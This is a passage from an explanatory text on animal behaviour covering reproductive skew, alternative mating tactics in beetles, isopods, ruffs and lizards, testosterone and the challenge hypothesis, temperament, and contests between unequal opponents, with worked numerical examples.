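Some results still favour concessions. In *Reproductive concessions between related and unrelated members promote eusociality in bees* (2016), Andrade, Miranda and colleagues concluded that dominant females of an orchid bee control reproduction but leave part of it to both related and unrelated subordinates. In such cases it is hard to show that the dominant could have taken the subordinates' share.

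### How well the theory has held up

Nonacs and Hager reviewed the tests and found that the theory predicts differences between species or populations reasonably well, but not differences between groups within the same population. Within populations, 34 of 45 correlations between the models' variables and skew or aggression were not statistically significant, including 21 of the 27 between relatedness and skew. They took this as a strong rejection of the idea that animals keep track of relatedness and strength and adjust their shares of reproduction accordingly.

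They also criticised the tug-of-war model. Its oddest predictions, which researchers have almost never tested, are that subordinates always put more effort into competing than dominants do and that unrelated animals waste half of their potential output. Neither matches what biologists see in most groups. Both predictions assume that extra effort always brings a proportional return. If the return is S-shaped instead, the dominant may compete harder, or the subordinate may not compete at all. A researcher could therefore make the model fit any data by choosing the right curve.

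The newest of these reviews, Olivier's *Individual differences and variation in the reproductive strategies of cooperative breeders* (2023), again found no link between relatedness and skew in most cases (31 of 45). Measured against the original predictions, 67.5% of the results fitted the tug-of-war model, 26% the concession model and 18% the restraint model (a result can fit more than one). But the tug-of-war model predicts no effect of relatedness, so any study too small to detect an effect counts in its favour.

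Olivier could calculate the size of the effect of relatedness on skew in the 16 cases that were reported in enough detail, which may not be typical. On average, skew increased with relatedness by about half a standard deviation, and the average was still 0.41 in the ten cases where no significant link had been reported. Many of the null results therefore probably missed a real effect in the direction that the concession model predicts.

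Defenders of the theory think many researchers were wrong to test concession and restraint as rival models. Buston, Reeve and colleagues (2007), in *Reproductive skew and the evolution of group dissolution tactics*, argue that the two are the same model with the roles reversed. In both, one animal, the allocator, controls the split and leaves its partner just enough to keep the group together. The allocator's share increases with relatedness, with the group's productivity and with the difficulty of breeding elsewhere. If dominants are the allocators in some groups and subordinates in others, opposite trends in the dominant's share could cancel out.

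The table also supports a related defence. As relatedness rises, the smallest share a subordinate should accept falls by the same amount as the largest share a dominant should tolerate rises. A pair that settled halfway between the two would therefore give the subordinate 30% whether or not they were related. *Reproductive Skew in cooperatively-breeding-birds* says that the word "concede" has misled people into expecting no open conflict, when a dominant may have to enforce the split.

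Olivier offers two further reasons why the expected correlations might not appear. One is that a subordinate with good prospects elsewhere may also be a better helper. If *x* rises from 0.4 to 0.5 and *k* from 1.5 to 1.7, an unrelated subordinate's minimum share increases from 27% to 29%, but a sibling's decreases from 20% to 18%. The other is that selection may favour subordinates that do not reveal their relatedness, because a sibling that the dominant takes for a stranger can demand 27% instead of 20%.

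These defences reconcile the theory with the missing correlations, but they also make the theory harder to refute. The lower limit is still testable, because no subordinate should stay for less than it could get by leaving. Nonacs and Hager found four studies that had estimated both amounts. Only the one on moorhens, in which two females may lay in the same nest, was consistent with the limit. In carpenter bees, acorn woodpeckers and paper wasps, some subordinates seemed to do worse by staying. The chance of inheriting the nest might make up the difference, but an estimate for paper wasps suggested that it was not enough for distant relatives and strangers.

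Paper wasps may instead follow a simpler rule, joining only apparent full sisters and letting one female lay all the eggs. Nonacs compared hypothetical wasps that followed this rule with others that adjusted each female's share of reproduction to relatedness. Even when both kinds sometimes misjudged who their sisters were, the wasps that adjusted shares always did better, but often by a trivial amount. If recognising degrees of kinship takes any effort, selection may be too weak to produce the careful bargaining that the models describe.

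## Fighters, sneakers and other alternative tactics

A subordinate mongoose that has a litter gets some of what dominants fight over without having won a fight. Males competing for females often do the same. Biologists call distinct ways of competing for mates within one sex alternative reproductive tactics. Among Alpine chamois, some males defend an area and others trespass on it, according to *Male reproductive tactics in house mice*, and male striped mice can switch from holding a territory to roaming. *Alternative reproductive strategies and tactics* (Gross, 1996) describes a ground-nesting bee whose large, wingless males mate inside the nest, while smaller, winged males mate outside it.

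### One rule or several inherited types

These differences have two main explanations, which predict different payoffs. One is a conditional strategy, in which every male inherits the same rule, such as "fight if large, sneak if small." Under such a rule, sneakers, like small animals that yield, may do worse than fighters but better than if they had fought.

Alternative tactics can also be a genetic polymorphism, in which males inherit different types. A type that left fewer offspring on average would become rarer every generation until it vanished, so types that persist must leave equally many in the long run. This can happen if each type does better when it is rare. Sneakers, for example, have plenty of females to visit when most males are fighters, but they compete with each other more as they become common.

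Gross found hundreds of examples that looked like conditional strategies and only a few that might be inherited types. He knew of no documented case of a mixed strategy, in which each male would choose his tactic at random.

A resemblance between fathers and sons can't show which explanation is right. If body size is partly inherited and determines which tactic a male uses, sneakers will tend to have sneaker sons even though all males carry the same rule. To show a polymorphism, researchers have to find gene variants that determine a male's type directly.

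### The switch point

Gross described the conditional strategy with a graph of a male's expected offspring against his status, which is often measured by body size. The line for fighting starts low, because small males lose, and rises steeply. The line for sneaking starts higher and rises less, because size helps a sneaker less. The lines cross at the switch point, above which a male can expect more offspring from fighting than from sneaking.

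Suppose that male sizes are spread evenly from 0 to 10, that fighting brings a male as many offspring as his size, and that sneaking brings him 3 plus a quarter of his size. The two tactics do equally well only at the switch point, size 4, where each brings 4 offspring. The 40% of males below that size sneak and average 3.5 offspring, while the larger males fight and average 7. A male of size 2 still does best to sneak, because fighting would bring him only 2 offspring instead of 3.5.

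The switch point moves when conditions change. If crowding leads to more fights and reduces every fighter's payoff by 1.5, the lines cross at size 6, and 60% of males should sneak. But sneakers also compete with each other. If the payoff from sneaking falls by 0.5 each time another 10% of all males sneak, the switch point moves only to 5.2. A male's size relative to his rivals also matters. In Gross's example, a 10 cm male sneaks in a group with a 15 cm male but fights in a group with a 5 cm one.

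The payoffs can also explain why males often come in two distinct forms with few in between. In bluegill sunfish, medium-sized males are too small to compete with territorial males and too large to reach females unnoticed, according to *Alternative reproductive tactics and life history* (2010).

### Horned and hornless beetles

The dung beetle *Onthophagus acuminatus* lives in Central American forests. Its females dig tunnels under howler monkey dung, where they feed, mate and lay eggs. A male's adult size depends mainly on how much food he had as a larva. Males that grow beyond a threshold size develop a pair of long horns, and smaller males have short horns or none.

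Emlen (1997), in *Alternative reproductive tactics and male-dimorphism in the horned beetle Onthophagus acuminatus*, watched the beetles tunnel through soil between two panes of glass, under red light, which the beetles cannot see. Horned males guarded the tunnels of females and fought every male that tried to enter. Hornless males tried to slip past the guard at the entrance or dug side tunnels. Of 24 side tunnels, 16 met the main tunnel below the guard. Guards caught and evicted the sneaker in 30 of 43 entries. Sneakers that reached the female mated and left at once.

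When Emlen put single males with a female, all of them stayed in her tunnel, including the seven hornless ones. When he put a horned and a hornless male with one female, the horned male guarded the tunnel in all nine trials and the hornless male sneaked. Hornless males will therefore guard a tunnel, but they stop when a stronger rival is present. After an eviction, horned males nearly always left to look for another tunnel (30 of 31), while hornless males usually stayed close by and tried again (27 of 34).

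Size and horns both help a guard. Between males with equal horns, the larger won 9 of 10 fights, and between males of equal size, longer horns helped if the difference in length was large. Horns would probably hinder a sneaker. In the related species *Onthophagus taurus*, short-horned males run faster through tunnels than long-horned males of the same size. Growing horns also delays development, which exposes larvae to parasitic worms for longer.

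Horned males had 9 of the 12 matings in the trials with both kinds of male. This does not show how well sneaking works in the forest, because a side tunnel there can reach several guarded tunnels, which was impossible in Emlen's chambers. *Status-dependent selection in the dimorphic beetle Onthophagus taurus* (2001) was the first study to measure the two payoff lines, and it reports that these lines supported the switch-point model.

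Predictions about how the switch point moves have had mixed results. Wild populations of *Onthophagus taurus* fit the expectation that males need to be larger to benefit from horns where beetles are more crowded. A larva develops alone inside a ball of dung, so only its mother can tell how crowded the population is. In *Maternal effects on male weaponry*, Buzatto, Tomkins and Simmons (2012) therefore tested the expectation by keeping females either alone or in groups of 20 before they mated. The horned sons of crowded mothers had longer horns, which should help when fights are more frequent, but crowded mothers did not have more hornless sons.

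### Inherited types in an isopod and a ruff

The isopod *Paracerceis sculpta*, a small crustacean, breeds inside sponges in the Gulf of California and has three inherited types of male. Large alpha males defend groups of females in the sponge's cavity. Beta males look and behave like females, and tiny gamma males slip in unnoticed. Shuster and Wade (1991), in *Equal mating success among male reproductive strategies in a marine isopod*, found that the three types had the same average reproductive success in monthly samples over two years. Individual males differed greatly in success, but differences between the types accounted for less than 0.1% of the variation.

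Of 555 male *Paracerceis sculpta* in the samples, 81% were alphas, 15% betas and 4% gammas. Females prefer to join sponges that already contain other females, and *Female copying and sexual selection in a marine isopod crustacean, Paracerceis sculpta* (1991) describes the resulting large groups as a "mating niche" for the smaller males. In *Bateman Gradients and Alternative Mating Strategies in a Marine Isopod*, Saunders and Shuster (2019) gave each of 41 males up to five females in succession. Each further mate added about 88 young for an alpha, 80 for a beta and 69 for a gamma. With only 13 or 14 males of each type, differences that small could easily be due to chance. The three types therefore seem about equally fertile, and a male's success in nature depends mostly on how many females he can reach.

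Saunders and Shuster also explain why sneakers can seem less successful than they are. Suppose that 20 of 80 fighters win females and father eight young each, the other 60 father none, and 20 sneakers father two each. Both types average two young. A researcher who studied only the males found with females would miss the 60 unsuccessful fighters and put the fighters' average at eight.

Gross was less convinced that the types do equally well. Shuster and Wade had not measured paternity for every combination of rival males, and they had left out differences in how fast the types mature and how many die while dispersing. No one had shown that a type does better when it is rare, either.

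The ruff, a wading bird whose males display to females on shared grounds, shows that inherited types can have unequal payoffs among males. Independents defend small courts, Satellites display alongside them, and Faeders look like females and sneak matings. An inversion, a stretch of chromosome that has flipped round, determines the type, and embryos with two inverted copies die. (The stretch contains a gene that Loveland, Zemella and colleagues (2025), in *A single gene orchestrates androgen variation underlying male mating morphs in ruffs*, linked to the types' different hormone levels.)

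Females carry the inversion too. In *Intralocus conflicts associated with a supergene*, Giraldo-Deck, Loveland and colleagues (2022) followed 186 captive females for three years. Faeder females laid fewer and smaller eggs, and fewer of their young survived. The researchers calculated how many eggs each type of male would have to fertilise for its share of the population to stay the same from one generation to the next.

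| Type | Share of males | Young fledged by a female while an Independent female lays 100 eggs | Fertilisations a male needs, relative to the average male |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | about 81% | 24.7 | 0.94 |
| Satellite | about 18% | 16.3 | 1.20 |
| Faeder | under 1% | 3.0 | 2.94 |

Inherited types must do equally well across both sexes and whole lifetimes, so a Faeder male has to do about three times as well as an Independent to make up for the poor breeding of Faeder females. The figures in the last column are calculated from this rule; Giraldo-Deck and colleagues did not measure how many eggs wild males fertilise. The estimate for Faeder females is also rough, since there were only 20 of them. Faeders could instead make up the difference by living much longer, but this seems unlikely because the females would need to live about eight times as long as Independents.

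### Lizards that take turns

The frequencies of types that do better when rare can also cycle. Male side-blotched lizards have orange, blue or yellow throats. Orange males control large territories with many females and can dominate blue males. Blue males guard their females closely, which protects against yellow males. Yellow males hold no territory and sneak matings, which works well in the large territories of orange males. Each colour does well when one of the others is common and badly when the third is, as in rock-paper-scissors. In the wild, each colour becomes common in turn, over a cycle of about five years.

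*The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game* (Corl, Guzman and colleagues, 2026) found only two variants of the gene linked to the three colours, where biologists had long assumed there were three. All 44 orange males tested had two copies of a variant called O, and 42 of 45 blue males had at least one copy of a variant called B. Yellow males had no variant of their own, and 16 of 20 carried B. Corl and colleagues infer that a male with B becomes a yellow sneaker if he cannot get a territory and a blue guard if he can.

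Two other findings support the idea that blue and yellow males share a gene variant. Some yellow males permanently turn blue late in the breeding season, typically when a territory becomes vacant. In 14 years of field surveys, blue and yellow males also tended to be common in the same years, and both were rarer when orange males were common.

Both explanations therefore apply to the lizards. Orange males differ from the rest by inheritance, so over a full cycle they should do about as well as blue and yellow males do on average. Yellow males can do worse than blue ones and still be making their best choice, because the difference between those two is conditional. *Spatial structure could explain the maintenance of alternative reproductive tactics* notes that the division of tactics into genetic and conditional was already controversial.

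This combination also makes the game more stable. Corl and colleagues simulated populations of 100 lizards for 1,000 generations. Populations that started with three variants lost at least one in 91% of runs, compared with 3% for populations with two variants in which 40% of the males that carried B turned yellow. One version of the new model cycled every six generations, much closer to the five-year cycle in the wild than the old model's 44 generations, but other versions did not cycle.

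Even a long-standing balance between colour forms can end. Side-blotched lizards have had their three colours for millions of years, but populations have lost some of them eight times. *Adaptive spread of a sexually selected syndrome eliminates an ancient color polymorphism* (Uller 2026) describes European wall lizards in which a new white-throated form has disrupted a three-colour system about a million years old.

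### Competing without fighting

A male that does not fight may be competing in another way, so counting fights can make a species look more restrained than it is. When a guarding male dung beetle sees a sneaker mating with his female, he mates with her again, according to *Testing for Differences in Metabolism Among Females and Dimorphic Males*. The two males' sperm then compete to fertilize her eggs.

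Sneaking also makes fights less worthwhile, because it leaves the loser with more and so lowers V. Suppose that a male who has a female to himself fathers 10 young, and that an injury would mean he fathers 8 fewer later. If the loser gets nothing, V is 10, which is more than the C of 8, and males should always escalate. If the loser can sneak and father 4 of the 10, the winner gets 6 and V is the difference, 2. In the Hawk–Dove game, a quarter of the males would then escalate. Gross reports a similar share for horseshoe crabs, in which males waiting beside a mating pair fertilise about 40% of the eggs.

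Danger can have a similar effect. Male guppies court less and sneak more when a model predator is nearby, presumably because courting makes them easier to catch.

Sneaking is not always the weaker male's tactic. Male coho salmon that grow fastest when young mature early as small "jacks" and sneak, while the others mature later, grow larger and fight. Gross inferred from his model that the fastest growers would become jacks only if this gave them more offspring on average than fighting. In the reef fish *Stegastes nigricans*, the largest males in a colony hold their own nests and also sneak fertilisations in their neighbours' nests.

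## Hormones, temperament and the limits of adjustment

A hornless dung beetle adjusts to his prospects within minutes, guarding a female when he is alone with her and sneaking when a stronger male is present. Funnel-web spiders inherit much of their readiness to fight and seem to keep it whether food is scarce or plentiful. Most animals probably fall between the two. Hormones are one way an animal can adjust its aggression as payoffs change, and biologists have studied testosterone most. Lasting differences in temperament limit how far an individual can change.

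### The challenge hypothesis

Testosterone is the main androgen, or male sex hormone, in birds and many other vertebrates. For a long time, studies disagreed about whether aggressive males had more of it. In *The "Challenge Hypothesis"* (1990), Wingfield, Hegner and colleagues compared hormone records from wild males of more than 20 bird species and proposed an explanation. As Wingfield (2005) later summarised it, testosterone and aggression go together only when social relations are unstable or another male challenges the animal.

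Goymann, Landys and Wingfield (2007), in *Distinguishing seasonal androgen responses from male-male androgen responsiveness*, describe the hypothesis in terms of three testosterone levels. Level A is the minimum outside the breeding season. Lengthening days raise testosterone to level B, which is enough for sperm production and normal mating behaviour. Level C is the maximum, which a male reaches only when rivals challenge him or females are fertile.

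How long a male should stay at level C depends on his mating system. In many birds a male with high testosterone feeds his young less. A male that has one mate and helps to raise the chicks should therefore reach level C only briefly, while he is establishing a territory, fighting off a challenger or guarding a fertile mate. A male that has several mates and gives no care should stay near level C for the whole season. Wingfield and colleagues measured the difference with the ratio

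R = (C − A)/(B − A)

Suppose that in two species A is zero and C is 6 nanograms per millilitre of blood. If males that care for young have a baseline of 1 and males without parental duties have a baseline of 5, their R values are 6 and 1.2 respectively. The hypothesis therefore predicts a larger response in the species that usually has less testosterone.

### What happens if testosterone stays high

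Researchers can test whether males would do better with permanently high testosterone by giving it to them. Wingfield (1984), in *Androgens and Mating Systems*, put slow-release testosterone implants under the skin of eight male song sparrows in New York State early in spring, and gave eight controls empty implants. Song sparrows normally have one mate, as all the controls did, but six of the testosterone males had two and another had three. The testosterone males' territories averaged 2,955 square metres, against 1,466 for the controls.

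This looks like a large gain for a small amount of hormone. The males given testosterone had less body fat in early summer, but four of the eight came back the next spring, compared with three of the eight controls. With so few birds, only a very large difference in survival would have been detectable. Wingfield had no figures on how many young the males raised, but suspected that the males given testosterone raised fewer, because a male that spends his day singing and patrolling has little time to feed chicks.

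Hegner and Wingfield (1987), in *Effects of Experimental Manipulation of Testosterone Levels on Parental Investment*, counted the young in house sparrows. They gave ten males testosterone when their first brood was about five days old, which raised the males' levels to within the natural peak range. Ten more received flutamide, a drug that blocks the hormone's effects, and nine received empty implants. The males kept the implants until they were raising a second brood.

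| | Testosterone blocked | Empty implant | Extra testosterone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male's feeding visits per chick per hour, chicks aged 11–14 days | 3.2 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Share of first brood that starved | 7% | 2% | 37% |
| Share of second brood that starved | 25% | 38% | 67% |
| Young heavy enough to be likely to survive, both broods | 6.4 | 6.9 | 3.2 |

The last row adds the averages for the two broods. Extra testosterone roughly halved a male's output. His mate made up for his absence at first by feeding the younger chicks more often than other females did, but she did not keep this up.

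If a male house sparrow with high testosterone raised 3.2 young with each mate, he would need 2.2 mates to raise as many as an ordinary male with one. The implanted song sparrows averaged 2.0 mates. The comparison is rough, because song sparrow young may depend less on their father, but it suggests that the extra mates could easily be worth less than they seem.

The males with blocked testosterone are more puzzling. They kept their nest boxes, mated normally and fed their chicks more than the other males did, though many of the young in their second broods were too light to have good prospects. Hegner and Wingfield did not know whether these males had fathered the chicks they fed. A male with low testosterone may guard his mate badly, or he may be unable to win a nest box. The experiment did not test the second possibility, because every male already had a box.

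Raised testosterone can also harm the male directly. Marler and Moore (1989), in *Time and Energy Costs of Aggression*, gave testosterone implants to wild male mountain spiny lizards. The males were active for longer each day and displayed more, but they tried to feed less often and caught fewer insects. Males of this species with testosterone implants also lose more weight and are more likely to die.

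A male that dies younger can still leave more offspring. Reed, Clark and colleagues (2006), in *Physiological Effects on Demography*, followed dark-eyed juncos, small North American sparrows, over nine breeding seasons. Males given extra testosterone survived less well but fathered more young with other males' mates, and had higher overall fitness than controls. Reed and colleagues had not expected this. If more testosterone increases fitness, selection should already have raised males' natural levels.

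They looked for an explanation in the effects on mates and young. The treated males' offspring were smaller, and smaller young were less likely to survive after leaving the nest. Young treated males attracted older, more experienced females than they otherwise would have, but these pairs bred poorly. These effects might stop a high-testosterone type from spreading if one arose. Alternatively, no such type may have arisen, because the junco's hormone system cannot easily produce one.

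Testosterone does not reduce paternal care in every species. Biologists have proposed that in species whose nests fail without the father's help, males become insensitive to the hormone while they have young. *Individual variation and the challenge hypothesis* (Bell, 2019) describes the overall evidence that androgens inhibit paternal care as mixed.

### The missing surge

The challenge hypothesis claims that testosterone follows a different seasonal course in different mating systems, and that it rises within minutes or hours when a rival appears. Researchers long treated these two claims as one, but most of the early support concerned the first. *Sex differences in testosterone and hematocrit levels reflect mating system differences*, for example, reports that male pectoral sandpipers, which have several mates and give no parental care, had higher baseline levels than male red phalaropes,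 which raise the young alone.

Goymann, Landys and Wingfield separated the two claims. For the second, they collected experiments in which researchers staged an intrusion, usually with a caged male or recorded song on another male's territory, and then compared the owner's testosterone with that of undisturbed males. A male blue tit has about 0.6 nanograms of testosterone per millilitre while he is feeding young and 5.4 while his mate is laying, a seasonal ratio of 9, but his testosterone falls when a rival intrudes.

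The seasonal rise was larger in species whose males provide much parental care and fight little, as the hypothesis predicts. When Goymann and colleagues compared responses to an intruder instead, the pattern disappeared. Species that raise several broods a year responded to intruders with a rise, but on average species that raise only one did not. The comparison covered too few species to correct for similarities between closely related birds, so something other than brood number may explain the difference.

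Some experiments may have missed a testosterone surge because of their method. Spotted antbirds showed a rise only after two hours of recorded song, while many experiments lasted ten minutes. Song sparrows responded only when they could both see and hear the intruder. But method cannot explain why testosterone drops in blue tits, or the results for black redstarts. *Life-history and hormonal control of aggression in black redstarts* reports that males showed no rise in real territorial disputes either, and that they defended their territories as aggressively as before when researchers blocked their testosterone. *Examining the Role of Testosterone in Mediating Short-Term Aggressive Responses* (McEvoy, While and colleagues, 2015) found that a challenge did not change average testosterone in an Australian lizard either.

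Females affect males' testosterone more reliably. Male white-crowned sparrows housed with females made receptive with oestrogen had about twice as much testosterone as males housed with untreated females. In superb fairy-wrens, which often mate outside the pair, *Sources of individual variation in plasma testosterone levels* reports that males' testosterone rises and falls with the number of fertile females in the whole population. Starlings, however, responded as strongly to a nest box alone as to a nest box with a female.

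Goymann, Moore and Oliveira (2019) proposed a revision of the hypothesis in *Challenge Hypothesis 2.0*. They concluded that experiments on birds offer "limited support" for a testosterone response to rival males, and that interactions with females matter more for rapid changes in the hormone. Moore, Hernandez and Goymann (2020), in *Who rises to the challenge?*, combined experiments on fish, amphibians, reptiles and mammals. Testosterone often surged in bony fish when another male challenged them, but results for the other groups were mixed.

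They suggest that fish differ because of how the males care for their young. In many fish, a female chooses a male already defending a nest, so fighting, courting and caring for eggs all happen in the same place and serve the same purpose. A father who becomes more aggressive guards his eggs better. A male songbird cannot chase a rival and carry caterpillars to the nest at the same time, so a rise in testosterone benefits him only when it directly improves his chances of reproducing.

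The revision fits the theory of contests fairly well. A rival at the boundary changes how much an owner has to do, but a fertile female changes V, what he stands to win or lose. The revision also leaves open what the surge does, since it cannot be what makes birds fight if many of them fight off intruders without one. Wingfield and colleagues had already suggested that it keeps a male aggressive for longer if the intruder persists. In spring, when testosterone can surge, song sparrows do stay aroused for longer after an intruder has gone than they do in autumn, when it cannot.

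### Fighting out of season

Song sparrows in western Washington defend territories all year. Soma and Wingfield (1999), in *Endocrinology of aggression in the nonbreeding season*, report that males react to a staged intruder as strongly in autumn as in spring, although their blood contains at most 0.1 nanograms of testosterone per millilitre in autumn, compared with 1 to 8 in the breeding season. Castrating them in autumn does not change their aggression. This suggests that autumn aggression does not depend on sex hormones.

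Further experiments showed otherwise. An enzyme called aromatase turns testosterone into oestrogen in the body, and in birds this also happens in the brain. Autumn males became markedly less aggressive after nine days on a drug that blocks aromatase, but males given oestrogen along with the drug were as aggressive as untreated ones. The birds therefore need oestrogen to defend their territories in autumn, but they don't get it from the testes.

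The likely source is DHEA, a weak precursor that circulates in the blood and can be converted by the brain into active hormones. *Neural Androgen Synthesis and Aggression* reports that song sparrows have high levels of it in the non-breeding season, when they are territorial, and low levels during the moult, when they are not aggressive. In *Dehydroepiandrosterone Heightens Aggression and Increases Androgen Receptor and Aromatase mRNA Expression*, Wacker, Khalaj and colleagues (2016) found that giving DHEA to captive males outside the breeding season increased their aggression.

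Making the hormone where it acts lets a bird defend a winter territory without also preparing its whole body for breeding. *Brain-Derived Steroids, Behavior and Endocrine Conflicts Across Life History Stages in Birds* suggests that this avoids the harmful effects of circulating testosterone at the wrong time of year. Selection has therefore been able to separate aggression from the hormone's other effects, at least in this species.

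Soma and Wingfield report that in winter flocks, birds with more testosterone in their blood generally do not rank higher, and subordinates sometimes have more of it than dominants. Yet testosterone implants can help a low-ranking bird rise, especially if researchers also alter its plumage to look dominant. High testosterone can therefore raise a bird's rank, but it does not explain well why most dominant birds are dominant.

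### Temperament

Suppose two spiders hide when a bird approaches. In a safe place, the first comes back out after 10 seconds and the second after 60. Where birds are common, the first takes 60 seconds and the second 300. Both adjust to danger by hiding longer, but the first is bolder in both places. Biologists call such a lasting tendency an animal's behavioural type, or more loosely its personality.

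If bolder spiders also attack rivals more readily, the population has a behavioural syndrome, a correlation across individuals between behaviours shown in different situations. The idea became popular after 2004, when Andrew Sih and colleagues pointed out that it could explain apparently bad decisions. An animal whose boldness helps it feed may also be bold near a predator. Bell calls this a behavioural spillover, and testosterone was one of the first mechanisms that biologists proposed for it. A male that cannot turn off the aggression he needs against rivals may stay aggressive when he should be feeding his chicks.

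Riechert and Hedrick (1993) looked for a syndrome in the funnel-web spiders. Earlier work had linked fighting to territory size, and speed in attacking prey to speed in recovering from a scare. To find out whether these two pairs of traits were connected, they tested wild and laboratory-raised spiders from the desert grassland and the streamside woodland. They scored how fearful each spider was in a test of its response to predators, then staged contests between spiders of equal weight but different scores.

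The fear score accurately predicted who won, although the first test had not involved a rival. Riechert and Hedrick suggested that the same genes might influence all four behaviours, but said that breeding studies would have to confirm this.

The ethologist George Barlow had reached a similar view with Midas cichlids, aggressive fish from Central American lakes. In 1986 he and his colleagues asked whether these fish win through "prowess", the ability to win a fight, much like RHP, or "daring", the readiness to attack that an individual brings to a contest. They found that a clear difference in size decided a contest, but between fish of similar size the more daring one tended to win.

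Daring and timid individuals could coexist in a population for the same reason that Hawks and Doves can.

### Females that kill potential mates

In some spiders, a female may attack and eat a male before he has mated with her. If she does this to every male, she lays no fertile eggs. One of two competing explanations, which Jonathan Newman and Mark Elgar modelled in 1991, is that killing is a sensible choice for some females. A hungry female gains a meal by eating a male, and she loses little if she can expect many more suitors.

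Göran Arnqvist and Stefan Henriksson proposed the other explanation in 1997 after studying a European fishing spider. The number of eggs a female can lay depends heavily on how large she grew before she matured. Selection therefore favours young females that attack anything that moves, and they continue to do so as adults, even when it is a male. On this view, the killing is a by-product of aggression that was useful earlier in life, and it benefits nobody.

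An example shows how selection could tolerate such a mistake. Suppose an indiscriminately aggressive female grows large enough to lay 130 eggs, while a calmer one lays 100. The aggressive female needs to mate only once, but she kills half the males that approach her before they can mate. If *n* males approach, the chance that she kills them all is 0.5ⁿ.

| Males that approach | Chance that the aggressive female stays unmated | Eggs she can expect to have fertilised | Eggs of the calmer female |
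|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 65 | 100 |
| 2 | 25% | 98 | 100 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 114 | 100 |
| 5 | 3% | 126 | 100 |

With three or more suitors, the aggressive female does better despite her mistakes. But a female that was fierce towards prey and gentle towards males would do better still, with 130 eggs however many males came. The by-product explanation only works if something stops such females from becoming the norm, which is hard to prove.

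The evidence is divided. In 2005 Chadwick Johnson and Andrew Sih reported that in an American fishing spider, females that were more voracious towards prey were also more likely to attack males before mating, as the by-product explanation predicts. In 2012 Simona Kralj-Fišer and colleagues concluded that in an orb-weaving spider from Madagascar, the quality of the male explained why females killed males better than the female's general aggressiveness did.

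Even a clear correlation would not show that a lasting temperament is responsible, because a hungry female has good reason to attack both prey and males. To rule out hunger, researchers have to feed females equally or test them again when they are full. They also need to know whether the females that kill males end up unmated. If nearly all of them eventually mate, the habit reduces their reproduction so little that selection may not have removed it, and neither explanation is needed.

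### Constraint or adaptation

A syndrome may be a constraint that prevents an animal from doing what would be best in each situation. The most direct cause would be a gene or hormone that affects several behaviours at once. Selection can then change one behaviour only by changing the others too, as the birds in Riechert's open plots seem to have done.

A less obvious cause is that flexibility itself has a price. An animal that adjusts has to find out what situation it is in, and it will sometimes be wrong. Suppose that half of an animal's contests are worth fighting and bring it 4 on average, while the other half would lose it 2. Yielding always brings 0. An animal that always fights averages 1, and one that always judges correctly averages 2. If it misjudges a fraction *e* of contests and spends *k* on each judgement, its average is

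2 − 3*e* − *k*

If gathering information doesn't reduce the payoff, adjusting beats always fighting only when fewer than a third of judgements are wrong. If each judgement reduces the payoff by 0.5, more than five in six must be right. A fixed temperament may then be the best rule available, even if it seems ill-suited to half of all contests.

The correlation may also be an adaptation, with each animal doing what is best in every situation and the behaviours going together because they depend on the same circumstance. Max Wolf and colleagues showed in 2007 how prospects of future breeding could produce such a correlation. Suppose a risky act, such as attacking a rival or feeding near a predator, brings one extra offspring and a 20% chance of death. An animal that can expect two more offspring loses 0.4 on average by taking the risk, so it should act. An animal that can expect ten loses 2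 on average, so it should not. The first will be bold towards both rivals and predators, and the second will be cautious towards both, even with no gene or hormone linking the two behaviours. The same reasoning explains fatal fights among fig wasps, but here it is applied to differences between members of one population.

A correlation measured at one time in one population fits all of these accounts, but breeding experiments can distinguish between them. Researchers select for one of the correlated behaviours over several generations and check whether the other changes too. A harder and more informative test is to select for an unusual combination, such as boldness towards predators and peacefulness towards rivals. If that combination appears quickly, the link between the behaviours was only a weak constraint.

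Ketterson and Nolan (1992), in *Hormones and Life Histories*, argued that hormone implants are well suited to studying how selection acts on traits, because an implant can create a kind of animal that does not occur naturally. If the new kind does worse, as the implanted house sparrows did, the natural hormone level is probably an adaptation. If it does better, as the juncos seemed to, it becomes more plausible that a constraint keeps the natural level from rising, though the harm to mates and young might also keep testosterone down. Implants also show which behaviours change together when a single hormone changes.

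Hormone levels have so far not explained well why an individual's temperament lasts. If the level of a hormone in the blood kept an animal's behaviour stable, that level should be at least as steady as the behaviour. Bell reports that analyses combining many bird studies found hormone levels no more consistent within individuals than behaviour was, and often less. The stability could instead come from the number of receptors for the hormone in the brain, which researchers measure much less often.

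Bell also suggests that an animal's temperament may partly create the surroundings that maintain it. An aggressive male may provoke more challenges than a peaceful one. If each challenge changes his hormones and gene activity, constant disputes may keep him aggressive. In that case, moving him to a quiet neighbourhood should gradually make him milder, which would not happen if his temperament were inherited and fixed.

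The remaining test is to compare populations, and the clearest results come from three-spined sticklebacks. If shared genes forced boldness and aggression together, the two should be correlated wherever the species lives. Niels Dingemanse and colleagues compared 12 Welsh populations in 2007 and found that aggression, activity and exploration were correlated in ponds with predatory fish but not in ponds without them. An experiment by Bell and Sih from the same year suggests why. They exposed sticklebacks to live trout, which ate some of them. Boldness and aggression were not correlated before the exposure but were correlated among the survivors, partly because the trout had removed fish with certain combinations of the two traits and partly because the survivors had changed their behaviour.

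## Contests between very unequal opponents

In Midas cichlids, a clear difference in size outweighed daring. A large enough difference in strength can also remove fights altogether.

Suppose that the stronger of two animals wins an escalated fight with probability *p*. If its rival fights back, the stronger animal gains *p*V − (1 − *p*)C on average by fighting and nothing by leaving. It should therefore fight if

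*p* > C/(V + C)

With V = 2 and C = 10, the threshold is 10/12, or about 0.83.

| Chance that the stronger animal wins | Its average payoff from a fight | The weaker animal's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −4.0 | −4.0 |
| 70% | −1.6 | −6.4 |
| 83% | 0 | −8.0 |
| 95% | +1.4 | −9.4 |
| 99% | +1.9 | −9.9 |

The two payoffs always add up to V − C, or −8, so inequality shifts the harm to the weaker animal without making the fight any less harmful overall.

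Maynard Smith and Parker found that below the threshold, even a rule under which the larger animal gives way can be stable. Above it, that rule is no longer stable. At *p* = 0.95, the stronger animal does better by attacking than by displaying, whatever its rival does. It earns 1.4 instead of 0 if the rival fights back, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival only displays. The weaker animal then gets −9.4 if it fights back and 0 if it leaves, so it leaves.

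The stronger animal takes the prize every time, and the two never fight. Two animals that shared the prize equally would never fight either, so counting fights cannot distinguish the two cases. Equally strong animals with the same V and C fight in 4% of their meetings, although each gets the same amount on average. A low rate of fighting is therefore no sign that the stronger animal is holding back. Observers have to record who gets the food, the mate or the site to find out whether it is.

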